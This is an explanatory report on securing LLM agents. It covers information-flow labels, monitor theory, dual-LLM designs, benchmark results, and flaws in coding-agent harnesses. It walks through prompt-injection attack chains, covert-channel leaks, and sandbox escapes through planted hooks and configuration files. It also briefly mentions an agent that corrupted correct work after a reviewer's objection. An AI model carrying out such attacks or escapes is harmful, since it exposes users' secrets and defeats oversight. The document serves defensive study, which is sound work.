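Using a second model is cheaper than asking a person but not very reliable. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals. Among documents of similar length, where the damage is harder to see, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the specialised programs. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked similar to the originals.

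Automatic code scanners also miss a lot. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older test on code from GitHub Copilot, in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people found it in 73.84%. A different model may help, since models often fail on different tasks. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code in 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. But to get the full benefit, someone would have to recognise which solution was secure.

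An automated reviewer can also introduce errors. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a reviewer called Jev that could send an agent's work back for revision. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.00% to 66.43% but lowered the rates of all five other models. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 87.86% to 81.07%. In one case, Jev rejected a correct sheet because it had blank cells that the task required, and GPT-6.1 Sol then filled them with the word "Keep". Sending Jev's objections to a person instead of the agent could have prevented this error, but the person would have to check every objection against the original task.

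## How labels on data can block leaks and tampering

Access control decides whether a program may obtain data, while information-flow control governs where the data, and anything derived from it, may go afterwards. In the bug-fixing job, a file permission can stop the agent from opening the .env file. But if the agent needs the file, the permission has to allow access, and it can't then stop the agent from copying a key into a public comment. An information-flow rule would let the agent read the key and still block the comment.

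Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls of the time regulated immediate access to an object but not where its contents could go afterward. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about sandboxes for agents. A list of approved network destinations restricts where an agent can send data, but it treats an API key and a harmless sentence alike. Telling them apart requires tracking the data itself, which no monitor can do with complete precision.

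### What a monitor can judge from a single run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop it before a step that would break a security policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Whether they stop a program can depend only on its steps so far, not on what it will do next or would have done with different input.

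A monitor can therefore enforce a policy only if it is possible to judge each run separately. If Π is the set of runs a program can produce, the policy *P* must have the form

*P*(Π): for every run σ in Π, *p*(σ) is true

where *p* is a test that a single run passes or fails. The monitor must also be able to recognise a bad run after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a forbidden operation. So is Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file yet.

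Preventing leaks is harder to express in this form. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition, noninterference, in 1982. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it, one party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other later receives. Let α be a sequence of actions and *a* an action by which an observer looks at the result. Let purge(α) be the same sequence without the actions that must not influence this observer. The system is secure if, for every α and *a*,

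test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α), *a*)

where test gives the output that the observer receives. For the bug-fixing agent, this means comparing the public comments from a job in which the agent received the keys with those from the same job without them. Any difference is a leak.

This definition of noninterference compares two runs, but a monitor can observe only one. Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) that whether noninterference allows a run depends on what happens in a second run from which the secret commands have been deleted. They use the term "hyperproperties" for policies that apply to whole sets of runs.

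No monitor that checks only single runs can block every leak without also stopping some harmless programs. For example, two programs might each read a key and post one word. Program A always posts "done". Program B posts "done" if the key begins with the letter K, and "failed" otherwise. If the key begins with K, both programs read it and post "done", but only program B's post reveals the first letter. The monitor observes the same steps in both cases, so it must either allow both posts, which lets program B leak, or block both, which stops program A.

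A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. The rule against sending after reading blocks both programs. Any message it allows was sent before the program read the key, so the message cannot depend on the key. According to Schneider, every monitor meant to prevent information flow enforces a policy that rules out leaks but also forbids some runs that leak nothing.

Rushby's *Security Requirements Specifications* (2001) calls the enforceable rule a "shadow" of the real requirement. He argues that engineers should still write down the real requirement, because an implementation can obey the rule and still leak data. His example is a system that protects its files but leaves the raw disk readable. Similarly, a rule that covers only an agent's file-reading tool would miss a shell command that prints the same file.

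### Secrecy and trust labels

Labels make the stricter rule more precise by letting the monitor treat a file of API keys differently from a public web page. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. Data can have neither mark, either or both, which gives four labels: {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}.

When a program combines data, Denning's model requires the result to be at least as restricted as every input. With these two marks, the label of the result is the union of the input labels:

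label(result) = label(*x*₁) ∪ label(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₙ)

Combined data is as secret as its most secret source and only as trustworthy as its least trusted one. For example, a summary of a secret file and a stranger's comment is both secret and untrusted.

Each destination has a limit, which is the set of marks it accepts. Data may go there only if

label(data) ⊆ limit(destination)

To prevent leaks, a public comment page that anyone can read could accept untrusted data (U) but not secret data (S). To prevent tampering, a tool that installs software could accept S but not U, because a stranger's text should not determine what the agent installs.

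The main difficulty is tracking labels through the language model. An ordinary program keeps its variables separate, so each can have its own label. But any word a language model writes might depend on any part of its context, so the safe assumption is that all its output has the label of the entire context. That label gains marks as the agent reads more.

### The bug fix with labels

Suppose the public issue page has the limit {U} and the installer has the limit {S}. The label of the context changes as the agent starts the job:

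| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the fix | {} | {} |
| The agent reads the public issue | {U} | {} ∪ {U} = {U} |
| The agent reads .env | {S} | {U} ∪ {S} = {U, S} |

The agent then tries to post a comment that contains an API key. The comment has the label {U, S}, which is not a subset of {U}, so the harness blocks it. The harness would block the comment whether the agent was following a stranger's instruction, making a mistake or carrying out a careless request from the developer.

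Now suppose the comment is only "I can reproduce this bug and am working on a fix." It contains nothing from the .env file, but the model wrote it from the same context, so it also has the label {U, S} and the harness blocks it. This is the same problem as with program A, because the harness has observed only one run and cannot establish that the agent would have written the same sentence if the keys had been different.

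If the agent had posted the harmless comment before opening the .env file, the label would have been {U} and the harness would have allowed it. Waiting to read secrets until they are needed can therefore prevent some false alarms.

The trust mark can block an action even earlier. Once the agent has read the issue, its context has the label {U}, which is not a subset of the installer's limit {S}. The harness therefore refuses to install any package, whether it is a malicious one that a stranger's comment recommends or a genuine one that the tests need.

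To let the harmless comment through, someone has to declassify it, which means deliberately removing the secrecy mark. The developer could read and approve the comment, or a small program could release it only if it matches one of a few fixed sentences. Removing the untrusted mark is called endorsement. For example, the developer could endorse the name of the package by confirming it.

Rushby models declassification with a trusted component called the Downgrader. Information may pass from Top Secret to Confidential only through this component. The rule guarantees only that secrets go through the Downgrader, so someone still has to make sure it releases the right things. A developer who approves every comment without reading it would undo the protection. A program that searches for the exact text of a key could miss an encoded copy.

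Garby and colleagues make each endorsement an explicit instruction in the agent's program, so a reviewer can find it. They also prove that endorsing data as trusted does not weaken the protection of secrets.

### Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

If one model reads everything, its context soon has every mark. Willison's dual-model pattern, usually called the dual-LLM pattern, avoids this by dividing the work. A privileged model plans and makes tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page by email:

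1. The privileged model requests the page. The harness stores the text as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The quarantined model reads the page and writes a summary, which the harness stores as another variable.
3. The privileged model asks the harness to send that variable to the user's address.

A hostile instruction on the page could corrupt the summary but not change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read the page.

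CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, combine this pattern with information-flow control. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how they differ. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program without reading any tool output. As the program runs, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks this record. A confidential document therefore can't go to an unauthorised reader even if the program tries to send it. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop but maintains secrecy and trust labels for the planner's context and checks every tool call against them.

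Writing a plan in advance works better for forwarding a report than for fixing a bug, because a coding agent usually can't tell which file to change until it has read the issue and the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that CaMeL and FIDES also assume tools with a clear meaning, such as one that sends an email. A shell tool has no fixed meaning, so there is very little basis for a policy on "run a command".

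Tracking the data correctly is also difficult. Denning gives the example "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", where *b* starts with a nonzero value. If *b* is unchanged at the end, an observer can work out that *a* was not 0, even though the program never ran the assignment. This is called an implicit flow. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL missed one kind of implicit flow because it raised a variable's label only on the branch the program took. A variable could therefore still count as public when its value revealed a secret.

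LLMbda, a programming language for agents, prevents this. In one example, a program tells the model "Set x = true" only if a secret is true. When the secret is true, LLMbda stops the program at that message. Marking the conversation as secret would protect this run, but in a run where the secret was false, the conversation would stay public and its unchanged state would reveal the secret. As the theory of monitors predicts, LLMbda blocks a run that it could have made safe because another run would leak.

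### Newer systems and what they cost in completed tasks

Researchers have built several successors in 2026 and tested most of them on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do tasks such as banking or sending Slack messages while some of the data contains planted instructions.

- SPA, by Girrens and Wang, has the planner write one complete plan for each request and checks the labels throughout the plan before running any tool. It also keeps the labels on results that it stores for later requests. Later planners receive a description of a stored result but not its contents, so an instruction planted on Monday cannot change Tuesday's plan.
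- Randori is an agent written in LLMbda. Its interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code and calls the model, comes with proofs that a computer has checked. The main theorem establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.
- ELBA, described by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, has the agent write programs in Haskell. A type checker rejects programs that use forbidden operations, and an existing library tracks labels while the others run. A subagent that has read untrusted data can still use tools, but only those that its new label permits.
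- FlowSeal, by Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, labels private records according to their owner. It checks every attempt to write or share data, and an isolated model compares the proposed text with the protected records before release.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0%, against 53.0% without label checks |
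| SPA, linked requests based on AgentDojo | 0.2% | 35.3%, against 62.5% without label checks |
| Randori, AgentDojo banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 | About the same as CaMeL without its policy checks |
| ELBA, AgentDojo Slack tasks with forced injections | 0 of 735 for each of four models | 294 to 351 of 735, against 494 to 558 without label checks |
| FlowSeal, privacy tests | 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence |

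The SPA completion rates come from runs without attacks and the ELBA rates from runs under attack, so the table is not a ranking of the systems.

The ELBA result is the strongest evidence that labels work when the model fails to resist an attack. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks on the Slack tasks even without label checks, so those attacks could not show whether the checks helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's prompt with the attacker's text whenever the subagent received an injection. Without label checks, 114 to 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and with the checks none did.

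This protection reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. Under attack, ELBA completed 40% to 48% of the tasks with label checks and 67% to 76% without them. The number of tasks SPA completed fell by almost half, mainly because the trust check rejected plans that used outside data in a sensitive action. Many legitimate tasks, such as replying to the address in an email, use outside data this way.

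Label checks seem to reduce task completion less in more flexible designs. With label checks on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. In the banking tests, turning on CaMeL's checks halved its completion rate, while Randori, whose checks are always on, matched the rate CaMeL achieved with its checks off. That result covers only one group of tasks. The two successful attacks on Randori don't necessarily contradict its proofs, which show that the system follows its policy but don't show that the policy forbids every harmful action.

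FlowSeal gave up very little, but it has a narrower purpose. It protects private records against outsiders who ask an agent for them, and its tests did not include prompt injection. Shim and colleagues also devised attacks that don't look like requests for information. In one, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a list of real and invented records, and the agent reveals which records are real by refusing to delete them. This is an implicit flow, because the agent leaks private facts without stating them.

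The new attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent whose prompt set out strict steps for checking consent. The prompt failed because the model did not recognise that those steps applied. FlowSeal's check runs on every write, regardless of how the model interprets the request. The check still relies on a model to decide whether text reveals a protected record, and that model could be wrong.

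When a label check blocks an action, the harness could ask a person for approval instead of letting the task fail. Zhou and colleagues cite an argument by Kolluri and colleagues that label checks can safely reduce the number of approvals, because people only need to review the actions that the checks cannot clear. This could help with approval fatigue, but if the checks flag something in nearly half of all tasks, users may still face too many prompts to read carefully.

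### Labels that spread and policies that are wrong

In the bug-fixing job, the agent may acquire the secrecy mark even if it never opens the .env file. The application loads its keys when the tests run, so strictly speaking the test results depend on secret data, and the agent has to read those results to find out whether the repair works. From then on, its context and every file it writes are marked secret, and the harness blocks it from pushing the repair to the public repository.

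The developer can avoid this by giving the tests worthless keys that need no secrecy mark. The developer can also isolate the secret work. In ELBA, a subagent can read secret data and return a sealed result. The main agent can pass that result to a tool without reading it, so the main agent's label stays the same. Isolation does not help when the main agent needs to read the result, such as an error message.

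A system could also let very small results through, such as whether a test passed. FIDES has an option to do this for yes-or-no values and short lists of choices, on the grounds that their influence is limited. Its developers left the option off in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a given run can't tell an intended release from a real leak of the same form.

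Labels also work only if somebody assigns them correctly. If a developer marks .env as secret but forgets a backup copy, the agent can publish the keys from the copy without breaking any rule. CaMeL relies on a separate policy for each tool, and Girrens and Wang warn that its guarantees hold only if all these policies are correct and complete.

The right policy can also change during a session. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Clearing the context and working out a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the context means choosing new permissions while untrusted text is still in it.

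### Covert channels

A label check can control only the routes its designers included. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. Even if the program cannot access anything it shouldn't, it can still leak the data it was given. It could hide information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can measure the effect. Lampson called the second kind of route a covert channel, because it was not intended for communication. Denning's model explicitly excludes covert channels.

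Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. An agent has many possible channels, such as the timing of a harmless web request. Blocking a covert channel can require slowing a program down or adding false activity, so Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry instead.

CaMeL had a channel of this type. Whether its policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, which reveals up to one bit. A single bit is usually harmless, and even the main theorem for LLMbda allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. But Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL ran inside an ordinary retry loop that its tracking did not cover, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. A 128-bit key would take at least 128 attempts, and a limit of ten attempts would restrict the leak to at most ten bits.

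### False content from a permitted source

A label that records where data came from does not show whether the data is true. Girrens and Wang describe a user who has an agent retrieve a supplier's invoice on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. Even without a hidden instruction, the agent may follow the right plan in the right order and still pay the attacker.

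SPA's trust check can stop this payment because the account number comes from an untrusted source. But a genuine invoice also comes from outside and has the same label, so the check will stop both payments or, if somebody relaxes the rule, allow both. To tell them apart, the agent or the user has to compare the account number with a trusted record of the supplier's details. If the number matches, the user can safely endorse it.

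Labels work better when the main concern is where the data came from. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries it fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and select entries, but the type checker rejects any program that makes one up. This prevents a common kind of fabrication. The agent could still leave out an important paper or choose the wrong one, and any mistakes in DBLP would end up in the bibliography.

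Data from a trusted source can also be misleading. The old Terraform file in the DataTalks.Club deletion belonged to Grigorev himself, so it would not have been marked untrusted, and a label check would have let the agent use it.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents, including EchoLeak-style data theft from Microsoft Copilot, the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT and the leak of keys from Claude Code through ping. For each attack, it identifies which of five security principles the product violated. Most attacks involved violations of more than one principle.

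| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions it needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | A trusted component checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted components | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design takes account of people's mistakes | 2 |

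(The written analysis of SpAIware also lists least privilege, which would make seven.)

Labels could have stopped SpAIware at two points. A rule against saving data labeled untrusted to ChatGPT's memory would have kept the planted instructions out, and labeling the user's conversations secret would have stopped the app from sending them to an outside server.

In the attack on Claude Code, labels would have attached the restriction to the keys themselves, so nobody would have needed a separate rule for ping or any other command that might carry them. But information-flow control depends on complete mediation, so the check would still have had to cover DNS lookups, including those made by programs the agent started.

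The researchers chose the attacks, so the table doesn't measure how often each principle fails in practice. Their definition of secure information flow is broad enough to cover almost any theft of data, which also makes the count of eleven out of eleven less impressive. The analysis explains how the principles could have prevented the attacks, but it doesn't test whether the products would have remained useful with those controls.

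All eleven attacks also involved an outsider. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, there was no hostile text for a trust label to mark, and the agent wasn't sending a secret to the wrong person. If everything in the agent's context was trusted, a label check would have allowed the deletion.

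## How data becomes code and running code becomes a leak

A label check covers data as it passes through the agent's tools, but it may no longer apply once the data is in a file that another program runs. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes a line into a settings file, and the harness runs that line as a command the next morning. The content has become an operation, and a data-borne risk has become an execution risk. A permitted operation can also cause a leak. For example, a test program that the developer allowed can read the API keys in the .env file and send them to a stranger.

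### Files that later run as commands

Many files in a software project cause programs to run without anyone typing a command. Hooks are the clearest example, since the harness runs them whether or not the model requests them. As *YUL* explains, a hook can reformat the code after every edit, or inspect a tool call and block it, sending the model a message instead of a result. Hooks are useful because they don't depend on the model's judgement, but for the same reason a malicious hook will run every time, however well the model resists attacks.

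Several other kinds of files work similarly. The harness starts each MCP server with a command from a configuration file, skills may contain scripts, and a shell runs its startup file when someone opens a terminal. Git can start programs named in its configuration. These are all text files, so an agent that can edit text can edit them.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories that contained a setup for coding agents and found at least one of three security problems in 409 of them (15.4%). The most common, in 9.8% of the repositories, was an MCP server listed without a version number, so the same file could start different code later. The other two were settings that let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking, such as any Python program (2.5%), and skills with similarly broad permissions (3.8%).

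The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tools, and the study examined the files' contents, not what happened when someone used them. The effect of an entry also depends on the harness. Kapner and colleagues' scanner, and a second program they wrote to check it, treated permission to use the search tool "find" as permission to run anything, because "find" can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve using "find" that way, so they had to remove 62 findings.

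### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. In 2025, security researchers found several ways for files in the folder to take effect without proper consent. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three reported by the security company Check Point. All three used a settings file stored in the repository so that everyone who clones the project gets the same setup. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change this file.

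| Reported | What the repository's files contained | What Claude Code did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A hook set to run at startup | Ran the hook once the user accepted a general question about trust, without asking about the command | A clearer warning (August 2025) |
| September 2025 | MCP servers, and a setting that approved them in advance | Ran the servers' start commands before the user could read the question | No MCP server starts before the user approves (September 2025) |
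| October 2025 | A different address for requests to Anthropic's model | Sent requests to that address, including the user's API key, before the user had answered | No network requests before the user agrees (December 2025) |

In the October case, Claude Code itself sent the key to the wrong address because of a setting, so a line of data led to a leak without any planted code running on the user's machine. The damage could extend beyond one developer, because a stolen key also gave access to files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace at Anthropic.

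Anthropic attributes three reports from this period to the same mistake. Claude Code processed the project's settings during startup, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Each fix deferred that processing until the user had agreed. This does not quite match the July case, in which the hook ran after the user had agreed to a question that was too vague, so deferring the settings would not have helped. Anthropic may have had a different report in mind, since Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a hook that could run before the user answered.

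Deferral has to cover everything that could run project code, and Anthropic needed several attempts to achieve this. Nizry found that Claude Code ran a git command at startup that could start a program named in the project's git configuration. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running that command before the question, but it still ran five others, one of which could be exploited in a similar way. Anthropic had fixed these flaws by 16 December 2025. Two popular families of code editors had a very similar problem with git a few years earlier, so the flaws were not specific to AI.

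Even checking a version number can run project code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that when Claude Code checked the version of the package manager Yarn, Yarn loaded code from the project. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), published in March, describes another ordering mistake. Claude Code read its permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to ask about trust, so a settings file could bypass the question. Rashidi compares two of the 2025 flaws to a known class of errors in which an action happens before the check that should precede it.

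Anthropic now advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. Waiting to apply a project's settings until the developer trusts the folder does not check whether those settings are safe, so a malicious hook will still run once the developer trusts the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu warn that an attacker could include such a hook in a pull request alongside useful code. They recommend reviewing configuration as carefully as source code, because developers tend to think of it as harmless.

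### Write protection inside the workspace

The agent can also plant a hook itself. If a sandbox lets it write anywhere in the workspace, it can edit the configuration files there. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent that can do little damage inside it could add a hook that later runs with the developer's full permissions. If the developer commits the file, everyone who clones the project also receives the hook. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing configuration files, even with the user's approval, so that the user has to edit them by hand.

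Anthropic and OpenAI both protect some files inside the writable folders. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, skills and list of MCP servers, shell startup files, the settings of some code editors, and git's hooks and configuration. Users can remove this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the entire .git folder read-only, along with two folders for agent configuration. This is simpler, but git stores commits in .git, so the agent presumably needs approval to commit its repair. Claude Code's narrower rule permits commits but requires Anthropic to identify every dangerous file in .git.

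Write protection can interrupt ordinary work. For example, switching branches fails if git has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and a user who accepts removes the protection for that command. Exceptions can also weaken the protection. If a developer allows a script in the workspace to run outside the sandbox, the agent can edit the script before it runs.

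Write protection cannot cover every file that will later run, because a coding agent has to edit source code, tests and build scripts. When the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Reading the changes first is therefore worthwhile, even after a fully sandboxed session.

Some agents keep a library of tools they have written, and use existing tools as templates for new ones. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that such an agent can reproduce harmful code from a skill it has only read. The researchers planted skills designed to encourage copying, and six models reproduced the code in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. With three of the models, the copies kept spreading after the originals were gone. A fixed warning in the system prompt reduced the rate to 6.7% or less. A new tool needs checking before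 the agent can reuse it, because the library can't be write-protected when the agent is supposed to add to it.

### Permitted programs that leak secrets

A program run by the agent can use whatever its environment makes available. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that this includes files, credentials and the network. In the bug-fixing job, the application loads the .env file at startup, so the test suite has to be able to read it. Every package that the application loads can usually read it too. A malicious package can therefore take the keys during a test run that the developer approved.

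*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an image-generation skill with hidden code that reads the user's SSH key and sends it to a remote server. The model need not handle the key. In another example, all the code is legitimate, but an instruction planted in a log file leads the agent to add the contents of .env to a report, which it then sends to a teammate. The user may have asked the agent to send that teammate a report, so a check on the type of action would miss the leak.

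One remedy is to avoid giving a program both secrets and network access. Codex's cloud version works in two phases. The setup phase installs the project's packages, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent has no network access. This protects the secrets from anything the agent does, but a malicious package could still steal them if its installation script runs during setup. The agent also can't run tests that need a real key.

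Claude Code can hide the key while letting programs use it. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file gets a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key into requests to permitted sites. This depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, sandboxed commands can't read the masked file, so tests that load it would fail. Unless users specify which site needs the key, the proxy inserts it into requests to every permitted site, presumably including ones where the public could read it.

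### Why file and network isolation need each other

Anthropic argues that a hijacked agent can leak secrets if there is no network isolation and escape the sandbox if there is no file isolation. Both claims are largely right, but they depend on different conditions.

The claim about leaks holds whenever the agent can read something worth stealing. In Claude Code it usually can, because the sandbox allows broad read access by default. Stricter read limits would protect the SSH keys but not the .env file, which is in the workspace. If the workspace contained only public code and the agent could read nothing else, file isolation alone would prevent a leak of secrets, although the agent could still download malware.

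An agent can escape a network restriction by changing a file that something outside the network boundary later runs. Users can set Claude Code to restrict network access without restricting file access. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then alter a shell startup file, a program the user often runs, or Claude Code's own settings, and so gain wider access later. A list of permitted domains would not prevent this, because it applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

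Even a small gap in file isolation can let code escape a sandbox. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (US National Vulnerability Database, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, which did not protect the project's main settings file if the file didn't exist when the session started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook that would run with the user's full permissions when Claude Code restarted. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. The sandbox now puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing protected one while a command runs.

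Escape is harder when the network limit covers a whole virtual machine and is enforced from outside it, because a planted startup file would then run behind the same firewall as everything else in the machine. The remaining danger comes from files that leave the virtual machine, such as a project folder that the developer also opens on the host, or a commit that colleagues download. The project's configuration files therefore still need protection.

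Some permissions are easy to miss because they concern neither an ordinary file nor a website. Programs on the same computer can communicate through Unix sockets, which appear as files. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively has access to the host system. Both kinds of isolation also depend on the sandbox running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless the user has set Claude Code to exit instead. Codex restricts writing and network access by default.

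### From a bug report to a lost key

Suppose the developer runs the bug-fixing agent with permission prompts but no sandbox, and a stranger has published a package that steals keys. The attack could succeed as follows:

1. The stranger comments on the bug report that a certain package is needed to reproduce the bug. GitHub accepts the comment because anyone with an account can post one.
2. The harness adds the comment to the context as tool output. A filter for injected instructions may let it through because it resembles ordinary technical advice.
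3. The model requests an install command. The stranger's text has now led to an operation with the developer's permissions.
4. The harness asks for approval. The developer sees a normal install command and agrees.
5. The package's installation script runs. The harness can't monitor it, and the operating system lets it open .env because it runs under the developer's account.
6. The script sends the keys to the stranger's server, since nothing restricts where the developer's programs can connect. The install command has now become a leak.
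7. The agent completes the repair and reports that the tests pass. It doesn't mention the keys, because they were never in its context.

The developer may learn of the theft only when someone uses the keys. Checking the agent's messages for secrets would not have helped, because the script sent the keys without passing them through the model.

A real attack in February 2026 followed a similar course. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a Claude-based agent to sort its GitHub issues. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an attacker reportedly obtained credentials to publish Cline's software by combining prompt injection in that process with a poisoned cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

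Cline's *Post-mortem* states that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, and that the altered version was available for about eight hours. Cline then replaced it and cancelled the token. The attacker had used the leaked credential to put unwanted code on other people's machines, so the data-borne risk became an execution risk again. A less restrained attacker could have installed malware the same way.

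### What each control leaves possible

The table shows the effect of each control if it were the only one in the bug-fixing job. These effects are inferred from how the controls work, not measured. The file sandbox is assumed to cover all the agent's processes and protect configuration files, but leave .env readable for the tests. The egress control covers only the agent's processes and permits GitHub and the package registry.

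| Control | Effect on the attack | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only a file sandbox | None, because .env is in the workspace | Sending the keys to any server; damaging files in the workspace; misusing a remote login |
| Only egress control | Blocks the connection to the stranger's server | Posting the keys on GitHub; deleting any of the developer's files; planting a startup file that later runs without the control |
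| Only input filtering | May remove the comment | Instructions that resemble ordinary advice; false statements; malicious code in a package the agent chose itself; the agent's own mistakes |
| Only flow labels | Block the install command, because the model has read untrusted text | Harmful operations based on trusted data; wrong edits; leaks of secrets that nobody labelled |
| All together | Very likely stop it | Damage inside the workspace; deletions through a permitted remote login; insecure code; an unlabelled secret posted to a permitted site; anything a person approves by mistake |

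Flow labels work well against this attack, but they also block packages that the tests need. If the developer approves the package to get the work done, the labels may not track what the package's script does with the .env file. The egress control then becomes the main protection. The two controls together are weaker than they look if the same tired developer approves both the package and the connection to a new server.

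Few measurements show how much each layer adds. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly. The full system, which included a policy layer and an operating-system sandbox, reduced the rate to 7.7%, and removing the sandbox raised it to 30.8%. The sandbox stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These results support using several layers, but they do not show how much file isolation and network isolation each contributed.

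### Whether the distinction collapses

Because the model chooses every action from the text in its context, all execution risks are arguably data-borne. The theft of the keys began with a comment, and even an accidental deletion depends on what the agent has read. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls the failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse". *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that ordinary programs enforce this separation with type systems, access checks and fixed control flow, whereas an agent often relies only on text in the prompt.

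Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. Attackers exploited this by getting computers to run data as code, so operating systems began restricting which areas of memory can hold runnable instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with language models and finds no equally reliable protection inside them. It therefore recommends enforcing the boundary between code and data outside the model, with policy checks on tools and labels that record where data came from.

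The causes of these risks may mix, but the points of enforcement stay distinct. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes the boundary between a model's decision and its effect as the only place where enforcement is possible. The kernel can refuse to delete a file without information about the text that prompted the deletion. Similarly, someone who compares two versions of a spreadsheet can find a wrong figure without knowing why the agent changed it.

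This reply works well when only one kind of check could have prevented the harm. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, in which case an input filter has nothing to detect. Several of Claude Code's startup flaws did not involve the model at all, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have prevented them. Such a model would not remove the data-borne risks either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call when the agent follows no outside instruction.

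The reply is less convincing for controls that examine an operation and its data together, such as an egress proxy that scans outgoing requests for keys or a label check on a tool call. The claim that enforcement is possible only at the moment of action is also too strong, because a comparison with the original can catch a wrong figure after the agent has written it and before anyone uses the file.

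Many incidents involve more than one kind of risk, but that is a poor reason to merge the checks. A company that treated the stolen keys only as a prompt injection problem might improve its input filter and still let any installed package read the .env file and connect to any server.
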